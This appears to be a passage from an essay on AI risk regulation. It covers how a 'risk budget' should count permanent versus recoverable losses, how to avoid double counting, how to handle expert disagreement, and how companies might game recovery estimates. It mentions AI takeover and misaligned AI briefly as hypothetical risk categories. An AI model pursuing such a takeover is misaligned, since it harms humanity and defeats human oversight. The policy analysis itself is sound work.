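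There is also evidence against such extremes. People's sense of brightness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical quantity, and pleasant feelings may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who chooses the ten good years seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best moments of their life. However, other minds might be capable of far greater joy than humans, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this argument.

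Their best objection to Dichotomy is that different groups might divide the available resources. Suppose a quarter of the settled star systems belong to people who use them in the best possible way, and the rest belong to people who produce almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 25 percent of the best one, even if each star system is either wonderful or worthless. Small changes in the division would change this value slightly. The objection would not apply if one ruler controlled everything, but that ruler could want almost anything, so the future's value could still fall anywhere between worthless and the best possible.

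Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who is unsure whether futures fall into two groups should give some probability to every level in between. If much more would be at stake under Dichotomy, the two extreme groups might still dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to ever more extreme theories, however unlikely.

Given these objections, it is unsafe to design a budget that works only if Dichotomy is true. But to decide how much a lock-in should count against the budget, a regulator would also have to know how valuable the futures in between would be, and the objections don't establish that.

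### Do lesser losses last?

Even if many intermediate futures are possible, the effects of a dictatorship or a bad constitution might fade over millions of years. If only the end of human-originating civilization had lasting effects, the lock-in and the takeover in the table would both have a charge of zero, the takeover because an AI civilization started by humans would continue. The option-value total would drop to 0.303 percent, from extinction and the few cases in which survivors never rebuild.

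MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who believed this would have no reason to follow maxipok either. Such a person would try to keep some human-originating civilization going, but would not work on aligning AI for that purpose, since an AI that killed every human could still continue the civilization. They reject the view because AI-enforced institutions and the division of space could make some effects last indefinitely.

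They suggest paying attention to any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. With the table's inputs, this could include everything except the disaster that kills 100 million people. For lock-in, they propose measures such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. If such measures halved the damage from the lock-in, the option-value total would fall to 1.084 percent, and the other two views' totals would not change.

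### Counting the same loss twice

The charges in the table can be added because no two of the events happen together. In reality, an AI takeover might kill most people and cause a collapse. Suppose half of the takeover risk, 0.25 percentage points, comes from such cases, and an assessor also counts them as collapses. Adding the two rows would give 1.5 percent, but the chance of a takeover or a collapse would be only 1.25 percent.

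Listing causes instead of outcomes does not solve the problem, because a single disaster could have all four of the causes that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish: misaligned AI, human misuse, failures within organisations and competition. They warn that these overlap, because competition can weaken safeguards, and people may misuse a system that also acts on its own.

Dividing up whole histories is safer. An assessor would describe each way things might go from beginning to end, put that history in one row according to the permanent loss it ends in, and then add up the probabilities. On the option-value view, the assessor would also calculate the loss once for each history. If a lock-in removes 5 percent of the future's value and the project later causes human extinction, adding the two losses would give an impossible total of 105 percent.

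Losses that follow from one another need the same care. The rebuilt civilization in the table might be worth 10 percent less because a dictator is likely to rule it. If the assessor also included that dictatorship in the lock-in row, the same loss would count twice against the project's risk budget.

Separate budgets for each company create the opposite error. If six companies each took an independent 1 percent risk of extinction, each would be within its own budget, but the combined risk would be 5.9 percent. A national regulator would therefore also need a total for all companies. In that total, a disaster caused by two companies' systems acting together should count once. But each company's own assessment should probably include the whole risk, because either company could prevent the disaster by not releasing its system. If each counted only half the risk, both projects might wrongly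 pass.

### Rules for doubtful cases

Experts often disagree about whether people could recover from an event. On the capacity view, a regulator who trusts two experts equally can average their estimates. If one puts the chance of recovering from the collapse at 90 percent and the other at 50, the average is 70 percent. The charge is then 0.3 percent, which brings the project's total to 0.993 percent. The project narrowly passes, but adding a third, slightly more pessimistic expert would make it fail.

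Under a stricter rule, the project would have to stay within the risk budget even on the most pessimistic estimate that a panel of independent assessors considers reasonable. That estimate is 50 percent, so this project fails. This rule makes sense when a mistake would be permanent and little evidence supports the optimistic estimate. But if assessors chose the worst reasonable figure for every input, the total could be far higher than any of them believed. They would also have to be just as pessimistic about the consequences of refusing the project. Otherwise they might block an AI system that would help stop pandemics, without counting the pandemics it would have helped stop.

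Averaging doesn't work as well when people disagree about values. Someone who thinks the lock-in improves the future would give it a negative charge. There are several ways to compare amounts of value between moral theories, but MacAskill and Assadi note that philosophers have not agreed on one, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. It would be more honest to publish a separate total for each set of values and say which set the decision relies on.

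A rule that uses the word "unrecoverable" must also define it in a way assessors can apply. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an outcome is "irremediable" if severe harm is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Some doubtful cases are never assessed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific threats that the company has named and can measure. If a risk budget worked the same way, the gradual handover of decisions to AI might go uncounted simply because nobody knew how to test for it. A regulator could instead reserve part of the budget for losses nobody has yet estimated. With 0.3 percentage points set aside, the invented project would no longer pass on the capacity view,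 since its total of 0.793 percent would exceed the remaining 0.7 percent.

### Incentives to call harms recoverable

A company that wants approval will look for the input that is easiest to change, which on the capacity view is the estimated chance of recovery. Raising that estimate from 50 to 90 percent lowers the project's total by 0.4 percentage points without making anyone safer. The company might pay for research on how quickly survivors could restart farming, and publish only the encouraging results.

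On the event view, the company can do little about the chance of recovery, but it could aim to keep deaths just below the threshold. An event that kills 49 percent of people doesn't count against the budget, while one that kills 51 percent counts at its full probability. The company would also have no reason to spend money to prevent a takeover that kills no one.

The option-value view is even easier to abuse, because a company could claim that its project might make the future better. Suppose it reports a 10 percent chance that its AI will permanently spread values that make the future 5 percent better. If the regulator subtracts this expected gain of 0.5 percent from the company's total, the company can add a 0.5 percent risk of extinction and still report the same total as before. In a world of eight billion people, that added risk means about 40 million expected deaths, and nobody can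 check the benefit that is supposed to offset them.

Refusing all credit for benefits would prevent this, but a measure that greatly reduced the risk of extinction could then look bad if it had any permanent downside. One compromise would be to give credit for reducing a danger that is already on the list, but not for making a safe future better. A company that lowered the chance of extinction could then use the reduction to offset another charge, but a company that promised better values could not.

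The regulator could also require every company to use standard recovery estimates that independent assessors publish for each kind of catastrophe. A company that wanted a more favorable estimate would need to show that its preparations worked, for instance by running a town's water supply for a month without AI. Such a test would be weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, but better than the company's own opinion.

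### A separate limit for recoverable mass death

The disaster that kills 100 million people counts as only 0.003 percent against the 1 percent budget on the capacity and option-value views, and as nothing on the event view. Even if the project were certain to cause it, the disaster would count as only 0.1 percent on the first two views, a tenth of the budget. No sensible regulator would approve such a project, so a budget for permanent losses can't be the only limit.

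Converting deaths into a share of the future's value would not help, because comparing the people who would die with everyone who might ever live makes the disaster look trivial. Bostrom estimates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are possible, so 100 million deaths would be at most one part in a hundred million.

A separate limit could apply to mass death regardless of what happens afterwards. For example, a regulator might allow no more than a 0.1 percent chance that a project kills over 10 million people. The project in the table has a 4.2 percent chance of doing so, through extinction, collapse or the smaller disaster, so it would fail on any view of recoverability. Extinction would count towards both limits without being double counted, because the regulator would never add the two totals. The regulator would still need the limit on permanent losses, because a takeover that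 killed no one would not count towards the limit on deaths.

The two limits could conflict. Suppose an AI system that designs vaccines would lower the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, but terrorists might misuse it, adding a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people. The system would break the limit on mass death, although on average it would save 24 million lives by preventing extinction and cause 1 million deaths through the disaster. If the limit instead applied to expected deaths minus the deaths the system would prevent, the company could release it. But the company would then have a reason to exaggerate how many deaths its system would prevent.
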